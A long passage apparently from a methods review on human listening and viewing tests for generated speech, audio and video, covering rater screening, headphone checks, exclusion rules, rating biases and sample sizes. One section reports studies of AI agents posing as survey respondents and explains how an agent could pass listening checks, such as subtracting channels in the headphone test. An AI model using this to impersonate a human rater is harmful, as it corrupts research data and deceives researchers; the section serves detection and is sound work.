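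Several groups mix paired comparisons with ratings of single videos. In *TV2TV* (2025), a paper on a video generator that users steer with text, raters compared two videos for visual quality but judged one video at a time on whether it followed an instruction. In *AVGen-Bench* (2026), raters chose between two videos for the quality of the speech, with the required lines displayed so that they could check the words. For writing that appeared in the picture, they graded each video as good, OK or poor, because two systems that both produced gibberish would tie in a paired choice.

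*Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) evaluates programs that rewrite a user's request before it reaches a video generator. Sixty trained experts compared results on three criteria, and for each they could pick one side, "both good" or "both bad". The music raters in *MR-FlowDPO* had the same options. Offering two kinds of tie is useful only if the researchers report them separately.

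The way researchers count ties can change how strong a result looks. In *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight annotators judged each comparison a win, a loss or a tie. The paper reports a "decisive preference rate" that leaves out the ties. If a new system had 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties, this rate would be 60%, although raters preferred the system in only 30% of comparisons. The paper also reports the full split, so readers can see how many comparisons were ties.

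Comparisons often rely on only a few people's judgments. *MSAVBench* (2026) collected 1,200 choices among 16 generators from 30 experts, which is ten per pair of generators if they were spread evenly. In *MSBench* (2026), three annotators judged 540 pairs of videos, but all three saw only 30 pairs, so each of the other 510 depends on one person's opinion. The 30 shared pairs are meant to measure agreement between the annotators, but they give only a rough estimate of it.

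Agreement among annotators also affects how well a test can validate an automatic measure. *NarrLV* reports that its measure matched people's preferences better on pairs where all three annotators agreed than on those where only two did. Unanimous pairs probably have obvious differences, so a developer who checks a measure only against them will overestimate how well it does on pairs that are harder to judge.

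Researchers also have to decide how many videos to make from each prompt. Maduabuchi and Wang (2026), in *Event-Driven Video Generation*, fixed the seed, the number that starts a generator's random choices, and showed raters the first video that each model made from each of 150 prompts. Raters made separate choices for faithfulness to the text, quality and movement. Using the first video prevents researchers from picking the best of many attempts, but one video can't show whether a model that failed on a prompt would usually fail on it. For *Token-Level Video Reinforcement Learning*, each model made three videos with different seeds for each of 200 prompts, which helps to show whether a failure came from a hard prompt or an unlucky seed.

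### Sliders or paired choices for generated video

HEMVIP's validation is the fairest comparison of sliders and paired tests, because it used the same clips, similar questions and almost the same number of ratings as the earlier paired test. The two formats led to nearly identical conclusions. Sliders are therefore the better choice for a fixed set of five to eight systems and clips of about ten seconds, since one page covers every pair of systems. But Jonell and colleagues tested only videos of an animated speaker and called for further trials on other material.

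The advantage shrinks as clips get longer. If each video took three to six minutes, as in *NarrLV*, a page of eight would take 24 to 48 minutes, and by the end few people would remember the first video well enough to score it against the last. Paired choices rely less on memory. Raters can also answer several questions after watching a pair, whereas HEMVIP is designed for one question per page. But a rater's opinion of a video on one question may influence their answer to the next, as human-likeness influenced ratings of fit in the 2020 challenge.

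Sliders also suit a single round of tests better than a ranking that is regularly updated because, as in MUSHRA, adding a system means showing the old ones again. Nagy and colleagues, who collected votes instead, could add Seamless to their ranking with 4,000 more votes, some of them for older systems, and keep the first 16,000.

Neither format controls bias by itself. The gesture results became credible when the tests held constant everything except the quality being judged. A similar control would work for text-to-video. To test whether a generator follows its prompt, a laboratory could show raters one video with two prompts, the one that produced it and another of the same type, and ask which fits better. An attractive video that ignores its prompt would then score no better than chance.

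## Recruiting, training and screening raters

Listeners in a standard MUSHRA test need normal hearing. The ITU counts them as experienced if they can tell the clips apart and give repeated clips similar scores. Online laboratories know almost nothing about the people who answer their advertisements, so they admit many and discard some at each stage.

Ménestrel, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *ASR Ensembling for Phoneme Intelligibility Evaluation of Speech Anonymizers*, report how many participants they lost at each stage. To test programs that disguise a speaker's voice, they asked people on Prolific which of two similar words, such as "back" and "bag", they had heard. Of the 188 people who took part, 127 passed the screening and 102 went on to rate clips. Three of those failed the attention checks, leaving 99, about half of the original group. The study cost 371 euros, or just over 2 cents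 for each of its 16,168 ratings.

### Advertisement, filters and pay

Researchers can restrict who sees their task, usually by approval rate, the share of a person's past tasks that other researchers accepted. Lechler and colleagues required a rate above 97% and at least 100 completed tasks on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. On Prolific they also admitted only people who gave English as their first language and reported no hearing difficulties or cochlear implant.

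A high approval rate is weak evidence of careful work. According to ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018), platforms typically accept work automatically if the researcher doesn't check it in time, so careless workers can build up approvals. The same cut-off can also admit very different raters on different platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same survey to Americans with approval rates above 98% on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8% of respondents on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot to write their answers. They also found closely related internet addresses among 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents and none of the Prolific ones, which may mean that some people on Mechanical Turk were working together.

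Whether to screen raters by language depends on what the test measures. Lechler and colleagues cite a study in which listeners rated codec degradation much the same in a foreign language as in their own, but they expect native speakers to be better at judging intelligibility. A language filter therefore matters more for a test of accent or wording than for a test of buzzing.

ITU's 2018 report advises researchers to set pay by the length and difficulty of the task, and to pay people who complete the qualification stage properly even if they don't qualify. It also suggests a bonus for anyone who rates at least half the clips, because scores vary more when many people each rate only a few. Raters hoping for a bonus may try to please the researcher, so the instructions should tell them to answer based on what they hear. Yi and colleagues paid $3.42 for a session of 72 scores, or about 5 cents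 a score. In one comparison that ITU cites, unpaid volunteers from Facebook finished less often than paid workers, but those who finished gave more reliable answers.

These filters leave out people whose opinions may matter. Only people comfortable with computers join the platforms, and many join for the money, so their incomes may differ from those of a product's customers. Hearing filters remove people with hearing loss, some of whom will use the voice assistant or hear the announcement that the laboratory is testing. The panel's mean score therefore represents young and middle-aged listeners better than the public as a whole.

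### Checking hearing, headphones and rooms

P.808, the ITU's standard for crowdsourced speech tests, puts a qualification task and a training task before the rating task. The 2018 report suggests inviting three to five times as many qualified people as are needed to rate each clip, and waiting for them to return is slow. *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (2020) describes a free toolkit for Mechanical Turk that moves the qualification questions into each worker's first rating task. With this change, tests finished four to five times faster.

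Lechler and colleagues begin with a questionnaire about the rater's listening device, tiredness, hearing and most recent listening test. People often don't notice mild or even moderate hearing loss, so raters next take a digits-in-noise test, in which they hear six sets of three spoken digits against background noise and must get enough of them right. Turning up the volume makes the digits and the noise louder together, so the test works without a calibrated volume setting.

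P.808 recommends that raters use headphones, because people listening through loudspeakers are worse at telling clips apart. Many researchers check for headphones with an illusion called Huggins pitch. *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020) presents a test that uses this illusion and takes less than three minutes. The left ear receives a second of hissing noise. The right ear receives the same noise, except that in a narrow band around 600 Hz the peaks of the sound wave become troughs and the troughs become peaks. Neither signal contains a tone, but the brain compares the two and the listener hears a faint tone in that band. Through loudspeakers, each ear receives a mixture of both channels, and the tone is weak or absent.

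Raters hear three noises, only one of which has the flipped band, and pick the one that contains a tone. They must be right in all six trials, and someone who guesses has a 1 in 729 chance of passing.

Milne and colleagues had 100 people they trusted, mostly fellow researchers, take the test once on headphones and once on loudspeakers. The pass rate was 81% on headphones and 20% on loudspeakers. Allowing one mistake raised these rates to 85% and 30%. Some loudspeaker listeners probably passed because they sat close to the speakers and exactly between them, so each ear received mostly one channel. Some headphone users probably failed because their equipment leaked sound between the channels.

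The researchers then tested 100 paid participants on Prolific after telling them to wear headphones. The results looked like those of a group with 60% headphone users and 40% loudspeaker users, although some of the 40% may have had poor headphones or a noisy room. In such a group, about 49 of the 60 headphone users and 8 of the 40 loudspeaker users would pass. About one in seven accepted raters would still be using loudspeakers, and the screening would reject about 11 people who had followed the instructions.

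An older test by Woods and colleagues asks which of three low tones is the quietest. One tone really is quieter. Another has opposite phase in the two channels, so over loudspeakers it partly cancels itself in the air and seems the quietest. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II* criticises the original study for not reporting how often the test misclassifies each kind of listener. Milne and colleagues measured this and found that 86% of headphone users and 42% of loudspeaker users passed at the usual pass mark of five out of six. A person wearing a single earbud can also pass. Requiring people to pass both tests cut the loudspeaker pass rate to 7% but rejected 40% of headphone users. Rejecting that many is reasonable when testing 3D sound but harder to justify when testing ordinary speech.

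The Huggins test can also exclude people who are wearing headphones but have poor hearing. In *Development of an adaptive test of musical scene analysis abilities*, participants with severe hearing impairment struggled with it, so the researchers required only listeners with normal hearing to pass.

Background noise also affects speech ratings. The P.808 toolkit checks the room by having raters pick the better-sounding clip in each of four pairs. *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (2020) proposed this kind of check, on the grounds that a person who can't hear a small difference in quality is in the wrong place to rate it. In the toolkit, a pass is valid for 30 minutes, which cut raters' working time by 40% compared with checking every time. Ménestrel and colleagues repeat their screening, including the Huggins test, every hour.

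Lechler and colleagues ask raters about their listening device but don't test it. Yi and colleagues say they did not verify playback conditions. Some of the ratings in a crowdsourced MUSHRA score may therefore come from people listening on laptop speakers, which matters most when the systems differ only slightly.

### The training page

To pass Lechler and colleagues' practice page, a rater must score the hidden reference highest and the anchor lowest, and give no clip a zero. Raters who break a rule get feedback before they try again. A person who sets the six sliders at random has a 1 in 30 chance of putting the right clips at both ends on one attempt, and about a 1 in 10 chance over the three attempts allowed.

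The feedback also teaches raters what the researcher expects to find on each page. ITU's 2018 report instead recommends training clips that cover roughly the full range of quality, without suggesting to raters that these include the best or worst they will hear. That advice is for tests without an open reference. Raters in a MUSHRA test know that the page includes a perfect copy of the reference, but they don't have to know that the designer has also deliberately included the worst clip.

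Researchers haven't settled how long training stays effective. The 2018 report recommends that a rater's access to the test expire ideally within 60 minutes, and for speech after no more than 24 hours. The Technical University of Berlin submitted *Evaluation of training certificate expiry times in crowdsourcing listening speech quality assessment* to the ITU in August 2025.

### Checks during the test

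Two kinds of planted clip catch different problems. A trapping clip contains an instruction to give a particular score, like the hidden instructions in HEMVIP's videos. Anyone paying attention can follow it, whatever their taste or hearing, so it catches only inattentive raters. A known-answer clip, or gold standard, is so obviously good or bad that the researcher knows roughly what score it should get. It also catches raters who listen but can't hear the difference or have misread the scale. *Multi-dimensional Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (2023) mixes both kinds of planted clip with ten ordinary ones in each session. Adding many more would make the task tedious.

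Trapping clips planted in a test may also improve raters' behaviour, since earlier studies found that their presence alone made workers more careful. The P.808 toolkit includes a sample trapping clip in its training, and only eight submissions failed on a trapping clip in five runs of its test.

Playback gates stop raters from scoring clips they have not played, but they cannot confirm that anyone was listening. The P.808 toolkit accepts a submission only if every clip played to the end. Ménestrel and colleagues showed the two possible words only after the first playback, so raters could not listen for one of them in advance.

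The toolkit has separate rules for paying workers and for using their ratings. Workers get paid if they play every clip, answer the trapping question and pass a check that both earphones are in use. The researcher uses their ratings only if they also pass the room check and the known-answer clip and vary their scores enough. An honest worker in a noisy room can therefore be paid even though the researcher discards their ratings.

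Recommended session lengths vary widely. The 2018 report suggests at most 20 speech clips or 50 to 70 images per test. Lechler and colleagues' three blocks can add up to 78 clips. Ménestrel and colleagues' raters could do eight sets of 27 single words, but each set took only about a minute and a half. Short sessions limit fatigue but require more raters, who each use the scale in their own way.

### Removing raters afterwards

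Post-screening removes raters or scores after data collection. The ITU wrote its MUSHRA rules for experienced listeners in a laboratory, and Lechler and colleagues adapted them for crowdsourced listeners.

| | ITU's MUSHRA standard | Lechler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault with the hidden reference | Scoring it below 90 | Scoring it below the anchor |
| Fault with the anchor | Scoring the mid anchor above 90, unless more than 25% of raters did so on that item | Scoring it above the hidden reference (the same fault) |
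| Identical scores | No rule | Giving every clip except the anchor the same score |
| When the rater goes | Either fault on more than 15% of items | Faults on more than 20% of the pages in a block, with a minimum threshold of one page |
| Unusual single scores | Investigate, and remove only errors | Delete |

Suppose a rater, Carla, judges 12 pages in three blocks of four. Each page has the hidden reference, ITU's two anchors and three codecs. She gives the hidden reference 85 on page 2 and 82 on page 5, and gives a codec 100 on each of those pages. On page 7 she mixes up two sliders, so the reference gets 20 and the low anchor 95. She gives the reference 95 or more on the other nine pages. She also gives the mid anchor 92 on page 4 and 94 on page 9.

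Carla scored the reference below 90 on three of 12 pages (25%), so the laboratory excludes her under ITU's rules. Without the slider mistake she would have had two such pages (17%) and still been excluded, because the rules allow only one in a 12-page test.

Carla's mid-anchor scores would also have put her over the limit, because she scored the anchor above 90 on two of the 12 pages, including page 9. But suppose 12 of the 40 raters, or 30%, did the same on page 9. Filtering probably changed that recording very little, so page 9 no longer counts against anyone. Carla is left with one such page and passes that rule.

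Under Lechler and colleagues' rules, Carla's only fault is on page 7, where she rated the low anchor above the reference. They disqualify raters whose faults exceed one-fifth of the pages in a block, but one-fifth of a four-page block is less than one page, so they raise the threshold to one. Carla has not exceeded it, so she stays, and the laboratory deletes her page 7 scores.

The crowd procedure is therefore looser about removing raters at the end but stricter earlier on. Raters who break the training page's rules get no further blocks. Carla broke one on page 2, so in a live test she might never have reached page 5. She would then be missing from a report that gives only the number of raters removed afterwards.

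The rule against identical scores can also bias the results. Under the usual instructions, raters who hear no difference between three excellent codecs and the reference should give all of them 100, but they are excluded if they do this on two pages of a four-page block. The remaining raters are those who heard or imagined a difference, so the scores make the codecs seem further from the original than they sound to most people.

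#### Unusual single scores

Both procedures find unusual scores with the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores that raters gave one clip. If $Q_1$ is the score a quarter of the way up the ordered list and $Q_3$ the score three-quarters of the way up, a score $x$ is an outlier when

$$x < Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{or} \quad x > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Suppose the middle half of the scores for the hidden reference on page 2 runs from 95 to 100. The lower limit is then 95 − 1.5 × 5 = 87.5, so Carla's 85 is an outlier. On page 5 the raters disagreed more, and the middle half runs from 80 to 100. The lower limit there is 80 − 1.5 × 20 = 50, so her 82 is not an outlier, even though it is lower than her 85.

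The ITU uses this rule to decide which scores to look into. The laboratory should check a recording of the session for a technical fault and ask the listener whether they meant to give that score. It may remove the score only if it finds an error, and must say so in its report. If Carla answers that she preferred the codec, her score of 85 stays. Lechler and colleagues delete outliers without asking the listeners, which is understandable when hundreds of strangers have each spent a few minutes on the test.

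When scores cluster near the top of the scale, automatic deletion can remove only low scores. The upper limit on page 2, for example, is 107.5, which is higher than any score a rater can give. Deleting only low scores raises the averages of the hidden reference and of any system that most raters like, and it makes the remaining raters appear to agree more than the original group did.

### What screening did in the LILAC test

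Yi and colleagues fixed the screening rules for their August 2026 test of the LILAC codec before formal collection began. Raters had to score all eight clips on all nine items. On two extra catch pages, they had to rate the 3.5 kHz anchor below each of two identical copies of the reference. Their scores also had to vary.

All 40 people who finished the test passed screening, so the screening rules did not change any averages. The nine people who dropped out after training affected the makeup of the panel more than the rules did, and they may have been less patient or had slower connections.

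The catch pages were lenient. A rater moving the sliders at random would put the anchor below both copies one time in three on a given page, and one time in nine on both pages. But the average scores, 29 for the anchor and 91 for the hidden reference, don't suggest that many raters did this.

ITU's rules might have removed some of the 40 listeners. With nine items, two faults of the same kind are enough to exclude a listener, and since the hidden reference averaged 91, many of its scores could have been below 90. Without ITU's exception for weak anchors, the rules would also have excluded anyone who scored the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on the two items where it failed, even though those listeners were right that the filter had changed the sound very little.

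### For and against exclusion

Careless raters make real differences between systems harder to detect. If careful raters give two systems average scores of 80 and 60, but one rater in ten clicks at random and averages 50 for both, the measured means become 77 and 59. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, and the random scores also widen the margins of error.

The P.808 toolkit's validation study tested whether its filters separated careful raters from careless ones. The study repeated the same test on five days with different raters and compared how well the five runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between runs was 0.72 for submissions that passed all the filters and 0.29 for those that failed. For the known-answer clip alone it was 0.71 and 0.06, and for the room check 0.69 and 0.45. Detecting a headset through the browser made no significant difference, but this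 method found a headset in only 40% of sessions. The failed group was much smaller, about 11% of submissions, so its averages would have varied more from day to day even if its members had been equally careful. The gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it, but according to the study, the data can't show the exact effect of each filter.

The argument against excluding raters is that some rules test whether they agree with the designer. A trapping clip has a correct answer regardless of taste, but ITU's rule on the hidden reference depends on taste when the clips come from generators. *Rethinking MUSHRA* and the Amazon study suggest that the rule can then exclude a large share of attentive raters. The 2018 report goes further and recommends removing anyone whose scores correlate below 0.25 with the group's average. If most raters care about clarity and a minority cares about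 whether the voice still sounds like the same person, that rule can remove the minority and make raters seem to agree more than they did.

Agreement between repeated tests doesn't rule out bias from screening, because two panels chosen by the same rule would share the same tastes. The ITU urges caution with post-screening because listeners notice different flaws, and it suggests a larger panel to reduce any one person's influence. Removing raters who fail attention or equipment checks raises little concern. If a laboratory excludes raters based on their opinions of the clips, it should publish the results with and without them so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

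### AI programs as respondents

Most of these checks were designed to catch careless people, but studies from 2025 and 2026 show that AI programs now write some of the answers in paid online surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin collected 250 responses to a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in long answers, or who admitted using AI, but could not confirm individual cases. When they asked people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody. They also found no participant using an AI agent that operates the browser by itself, but such agents were not yet widely available.

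Later work has studied AI agents directly. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found simple uses of AI easy to detect. Existing text detectors performed close to chance on agents that imitated a whole respondent with a consistent persona, although these agents still left traces in their behaviour. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) compared 3,242 people recruited on Prolific in late 2025 with 360 runs of the same survey by nine agents, to test how well detection checks work. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study, cites a more reassuring comparison, in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of agents passed a video attention check.

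None of these studies ran a listening test, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI programs take one. A MUSHRA test requires no written answers, which removes the most common reason to open a chatbot. But people who use chatbots in surveys may still be poor listeners. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although the chatbots the researchers tried all got it right. The researchers suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

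An agent that can process sound files would be harder to catch, because most listening checks are easy for software. A speech recogniser can attempt the digits and the spoken instructions. Subtracting one channel from the other in a Huggins test leaves silence for two of the noises and a narrow band of sound for the third. If the hidden reference is an exact copy of the open one, a program can find it by comparing the files and give it 100 every time, so ITU's post-screening would classify the program as a very reliable listener.

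Laboratories can instead use evidence other than the scores, such as internet addresses, the timing of mouse movements, and sessions shorter than their audio. They can also ask raters whether they are AI. When Xu and Malkin tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on their own survey, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer questions meant for people.

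## Choosing systems and items, randomising, and deciding how many ratings to collect

Even careful raters with good headphones score the same clip differently when the clips around it change. One cause is that raters tend to spread their scores over the whole scale, which researchers call range-equalising bias.

### How far a score moves with its company

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect by having clips rated again in a series of tests, each limited to a smaller set of the best systems. They started with clips from 187 systems, including some human recordings, which 304 listeners had rated in one large MOS test. New listeners then rated the best 93 systems, and later tests narrowed the set to 46, 23 and finally 11. Nobody took part in more than one of the new tests, and each listener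 heard roughly 180 clips regardless of the number of systems.

In the original test, no clip from the top 11 systems received a 1, the lowest score. When listeners heard only those 11 systems, they gave many 1s. A system from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge fell the most, by 1.28 points on the 1-to-5 scale. In the three wider tests, the largest falls were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. Several of the best systems gained, but by no more than 0.15 points. Even in the smallest test, listeners gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

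The other systems in the test may not explain the whole 1.28-point drop. Cooper and Yamagishi did not repeat the full test with their new listeners, who may have been stricter than the original panel. They also chose systems for their high original scores, and a system that had scored high by luck would fall in any retest. They suspect that the 2011 system's original ranking was unreliable. But the same system fell by 0.89 points in the test with 23 systems and by 1.28 in the test with 11, and both panels were new. The narrower set of systems probably accounts for much of the additional 0.39-point drop.

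Cooper and Yamagishi also describe a retest of three systems from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. When other researchers rated them alongside four modern neural systems, each of the three scored a full point lower than before. Their order stayed the same, but a significant difference between two of them disappeared. The other systems in a test can therefore affect the gap between two systems as well as their scores. This may partly explain why the published naturalness scores of Tacotron 2, a well-known generator, fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, although those tests also differed in listeners, sentences and much else.

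MUSHRA's anchors do not prevent this. Zieliński (2015), in *Is a Multi-Slider Interface Layout Responsible for a Stimulus Spacing Bias*, made clips of graded quality by removing different amounts of the high frequencies from one 20-second jazz-rock excerpt. He arranged them in two sets of 11, which shared the untouched excerpt, ITU's two anchors and three other clips. The remaining five were fairly good in one set and fairly poor in the other. The 120 listeners, who had never taken a listening test before, each heard one set.

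The 7 kHz anchor was the same file in both sets, but it scored up to 27.3 points higher out of 100 among the poor clips than among the good ones. The top and bottom clips scored much the same in both sets. Zieliński attributes the difference to stimulus-spacing bias, listeners' tendency to place clips at even distances along the scale whatever the real gaps between them. When most clips are good, listeners spread them out along the scale, which pushes a middling clip down. The related range-equalising bias can't explain the result, because both sets ran from the 3.5 kHz anchor to the untouched excerpt.

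Zieliński suspected that the row of sliders caused the bias, since people may dislike leaving several bunched together. He gave half the listeners a page with a single slider, but the bias was just as large. His screening removed 16 of the 60 people who heard the mostly good set and only 5 of the 60 who heard the other, so the two panels differed somewhat by the end, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 27 points.

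Balyka and Zielinski (2025) ran MUSHRA tests with more than 120 inexperienced listeners, using scales with and without word labels, and found that the mix of clips distorted the scale more than the labels did (*Exploring stimulus spacing bias in MUSHRA listening tests*). Zieliński, Rumsey and Bech (2008) estimate in their review, *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests*, that errors from all biases, including those caused by raters' moods and expectations, can reach 40% of the scale. Zielinski (2016) draws on fifteen years of data in *On Some Biases Encountered in Modern Audio Quality Listening Tests (Part 2)* and advises against interpreting a score as "good" or "fair" just because it falls beside that word.

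### Which systems to include

Every system that a laboratory wants to compare must be in the same test, with the same raters. The other systems in the test also affect how well it separates the ones the laboratory cares about. In Cooper and Yamagishi's study, the top 11 systems form 55 pairs, and only 2 of those pairs differed significantly in the original test. In new tests with 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems, 11, 17, 25 and 25 of those pairs did, respectively. The 93-system test separated more pairs than the original with less than half as many ratings per system (128 against 304). Part of the improvement may come from the statistics, because a test with fewer systems has fewer pairs to correct for, but that correction can't explain why listeners use the bottom of the scale for a system they would otherwise have called fair.

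A laboratory that wants to separate close rivals should leave out systems that are obviously worse. If it includes them, raters will use most of the scale to mark them down and will give the good systems similar scores. The drawback of a narrow test is that its weakest system will get a bad score, which readers may take to mean that the system is bad. For speech, the strongest available rival and the laboratory's own previous version are usually more useful comparisons than a famous generator from 2018.

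Including several versions of one model can also distort a test. Suppose a laboratory enters its new model and four weakened copies, each missing one component. Stimulus-spacing bias would then tend to raise the score of a mid-quality rival, while four strong copies would lower it. Testing the copies separately from the rivals avoids this.

Sosa Welford and Pepino (2025), in *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish*, tried to limit range-equalising bias in a test with 52 voices, too many to hear side by side. They presented clips in batches of five so that raters could compare them before scoring, and used a pilot study to ensure that the clips in each batch differed widely in quality. This gives every rater a similar range from the first batch, but they did not measure how much it helped.

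### Sampling from the model

A laboratory running a listening test chooses a few of a model's possible outputs. Speech generators can read one sentence well and the next badly. Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter (2015), in *Are we using enough listeners?*, reanalysed the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, in which groups of listeners heard different combinations of systems and sentences. A system's average score changed substantially from group to group. Some of that variation came from the listeners, but a test with five sentences would do little to average out the rest.

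Laboratories often pick test sentences at random, which is fair but can be inefficient. Chevelu, Lolive and colleagues (2015), in *How to compare TTS systems*, point out that two versions of a system often produce nearly identical clips from a random sentence. Raters score these clips alike, so the average difference between the versions shrinks and may no longer be statistically significant. They propose focusing the test on sentences where the systems' outputs differ.

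A random sample of sentences estimates how much better the new version of a model is on ordinary text. A sample of sentences on which the versions differ shows which is better when listeners can hear a difference, but it exaggerates the average improvement. If the versions sound the same on 80% of sentences and the new one scores 20 points higher on the rest, the random sample will show a gap of about 4 points and the selected sample a gap of 20. Both figures are correct, provided the laboratory reports how it chose the sentences. The laboratory should select sentences by a measured difference between the audio files or by the type of text, because a developer who chooses by ear will tend to remember the sentences that went well. None of the sentences should appear in the models' training data.

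The choice of voice can also affect ratings. Sosa Welford and Pepino found that voices from the same company, made with the same technology, scored quite differently, and Girard and colleagues found similar variation in customer-service voices. Cooper and colleagues warn that when speakers differ between systems, a higher rating may only mean that listeners liked the speaker. If every system can imitate a voice from a sample, the laboratory can give them all the same samples. Otherwise, it should draw several stock voices per system at random.

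Using several seeds for the same sentence helps separate typical faults from unlucky draws, but it is a poor way to estimate a model's average quality. With 40 clips per system, 40 sentences with one seed each give a better estimate than ten sentences with four seeds each, because an awkward sentence affects all four of its clips.

However many seeds it uses, the laboratory should fix them before listening to anything and test the first clip from each. Suppose a generator garbles one clip in ten, and a developer makes three clips of each sentence and keeps the best. All three will be garbled for only one sentence in a thousand, so raters will almost never hear a fault that users would meet in one sentence in ten. If an online service doesn't let the user set a seed, the laboratory can save the first response and test that. If the finished product will discard bad clips automatically, the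 test can include that step, but the report has to say so, and competing systems should be allowed the same step.

### Randomising pages and sliders

ITU's basic reason for randomising is that if every listener hears the items in the same order, nobody can tell whether a score reflects a clip's quality or its place in the sequence. Listeners become more sensitive to faults with practice and later get tired, and in a fixed order these effects would fall on the same items every time.

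A MUSHRA test needs two separate shuffles. The order of the pages should differ between raters, so that no item always comes last. The assignment of systems to sliders should change on every page, because a rater who keeps hearing the same voice in the same position may start to score by position instead of by sound. Shuffling independently for each rater is enough in a large test. In a small one, chance can put one system first much more often than the others, so it is better to assign positions in advance, with each system in each position equally often, as the HEMVIP software does.

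In tests that present one clip at a time, a rater who hears the same sentence from four systems, scattered through a session, gets to know the sentence and starts comparing the versions from memory. A Latin square avoids this by rotating the systems so that each rater gets every item once and the systems are spread evenly over items and raters.

Deichler, Dabral and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Spatially Grounded Gesture Generation*, used one to compare three sources of movement for an animated figure that points at objects while talking. One was recorded human motion, and the others were two generators, MM-Conv-Flow and RePointer. The items were 23 short stretches of speech. Raters fell into three groups, and the rule for which source a group saw on each item was

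$$c_{(i+g) \bmod 3}$$

where $i$ is the number of the item, $g$ is the number of the group (0, 1 or 2), and "mod 3" means the remainder after dividing by 3. If $c_0$ is the human motion, $c_1$ MM-Conv-Flow and $c_2$ RePointer, the rotation begins like this:

| Item | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MM-Conv-Flow | RePointer | Human |
| 2 | RePointer | Human | MM-Conv-Flow |
| 3 | Human | MM-Conv-Flow | RePointer |
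| 4 | MM-Conv-Flow | RePointer | Human |

Each rater saw each item once, and the three groups together covered all 69 combinations of item and source. Each rater scored each source seven or eight times (it would have been exactly eight with 24 items), so a generous rater raised the scores of all three sources about equally. Deichler and colleagues shuffled the order for each rater but never allowed more than two clips in a row from the same source.

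With the rotation, no rater scores two versions of the same item, so any comparison within an item is between different people. On a MUSHRA page, every rater hears every system's version, so this problem doesn't arise and the systems need no Latin square. The rotation also has to be complete. In a MOS test with 11 systems, it takes 11 listeners to cover every combination of system and sentence once. If recruitment stops after 15, some combinations will have twice as many ratings as others, and a system that happened to get the easy sentences more often will benefit. Recruiting in multiples of the number of systems prevents this, as long as the laboratory replaces anyone it excludes with someone assigned to the same group.

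### When the systems don't fit on one page

A laboratory with eight codecs and room for four on a page could test codecs 1 to 4 on one set of pages and 5 to 8 on another. Listeners would then never compare codec 1 with codec 5 on the same page, and each codec's score would depend on which three others shared its pages.

Mixing the groups requires no extra ratings. Eight codecs can form 14 groups of four so that any two codecs appear together in exactly three groups. The 14 groups divide into seven pairs, each covering all eight codecs, so the laboratory can use one pair of groups for each item. Two pages still give one score for every codec, as with the simple split, but if the laboratory uses each of the seven pairs the same number of times, every codec shares a page with each of the others equally often.

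Mixing is impossible when the laboratory has already finished one test and wants to add systems in another. It can instead rescale the scores with the straight-line formula given earlier, as Lechler and colleagues do, although ITU advises against this.

Zieliński's experiment supports the ITU's position. The unprocessed excerpt and the 3.5 kHz anchor scored about the same in both of his sets, so rescaling linearly between them would have barely changed the other scores, and the 7 kHz clip's scores would still have differed by about 27 points. Linear rescaling corrects for raters who use a narrower or wider range of the scale, but not for nonlinear distortion in the middle, where most systems are likely to score.

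Lechler and colleagues have some contrary evidence. They added two codecs to their original set, merged the scores and compared a similar merged test with their in-house listeners' judgments. They report good agreement, but the check was informal and they give no figures. Zieliński also designed his two sets to be as lopsided as possible, and two groups of codecs of similar quality would probably distort the scale much less.

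A laboratory that has to rescale can estimate the remaining error by including one mid-quality system in both tests. If that system scores 60 in the first test and 72 in the second after rescaling, differences of less than about 12 points between systems from separate tests mean little. The shared system takes up one of the four places on the page. Rescaling is safer in the MUSHRA-1S format of Lechler and Balić, because there is no other system on the page to distort the ratings.

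### How many ratings

Wester and colleagues surveyed the speech synthesis papers at the Interspeech 2014 conference and found that more than 60% used fewer than 20 listeners, and about 40% used ten or fewer.

Researchers tested how many listeners are enough by drawing smaller and smaller subsets of the 2013 Blizzard Challenge listeners, 1,000 times for each size, and checking how the conclusions changed. The challenge compared 11 systems, one of them natural speech. With 30 paid listeners in soundproof booths, the ranking for naturalness correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from all 194 listeners. This correlation is slightly inflated because the 30 were among the 194. The same number of online volunteers produced fewer significant differences and a ranking further from the final one. Speech experts found many differences, but their rankings did not always match those of other listeners.

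Blizzard listeners scored each system five times for naturalness but only once for similarity to the original speaker, and the similarity test separated fewer systems. Most of this difference disappeared when Wester and colleagues compared the tests at equal numbers of ratings. For paid listeners under controlled conditions, they recommend at least 30 listeners, several clips of each system per listener, and at least 150 ratings per MOS. They advise collecting significantly more for crowdsourced tests but don't give a number.

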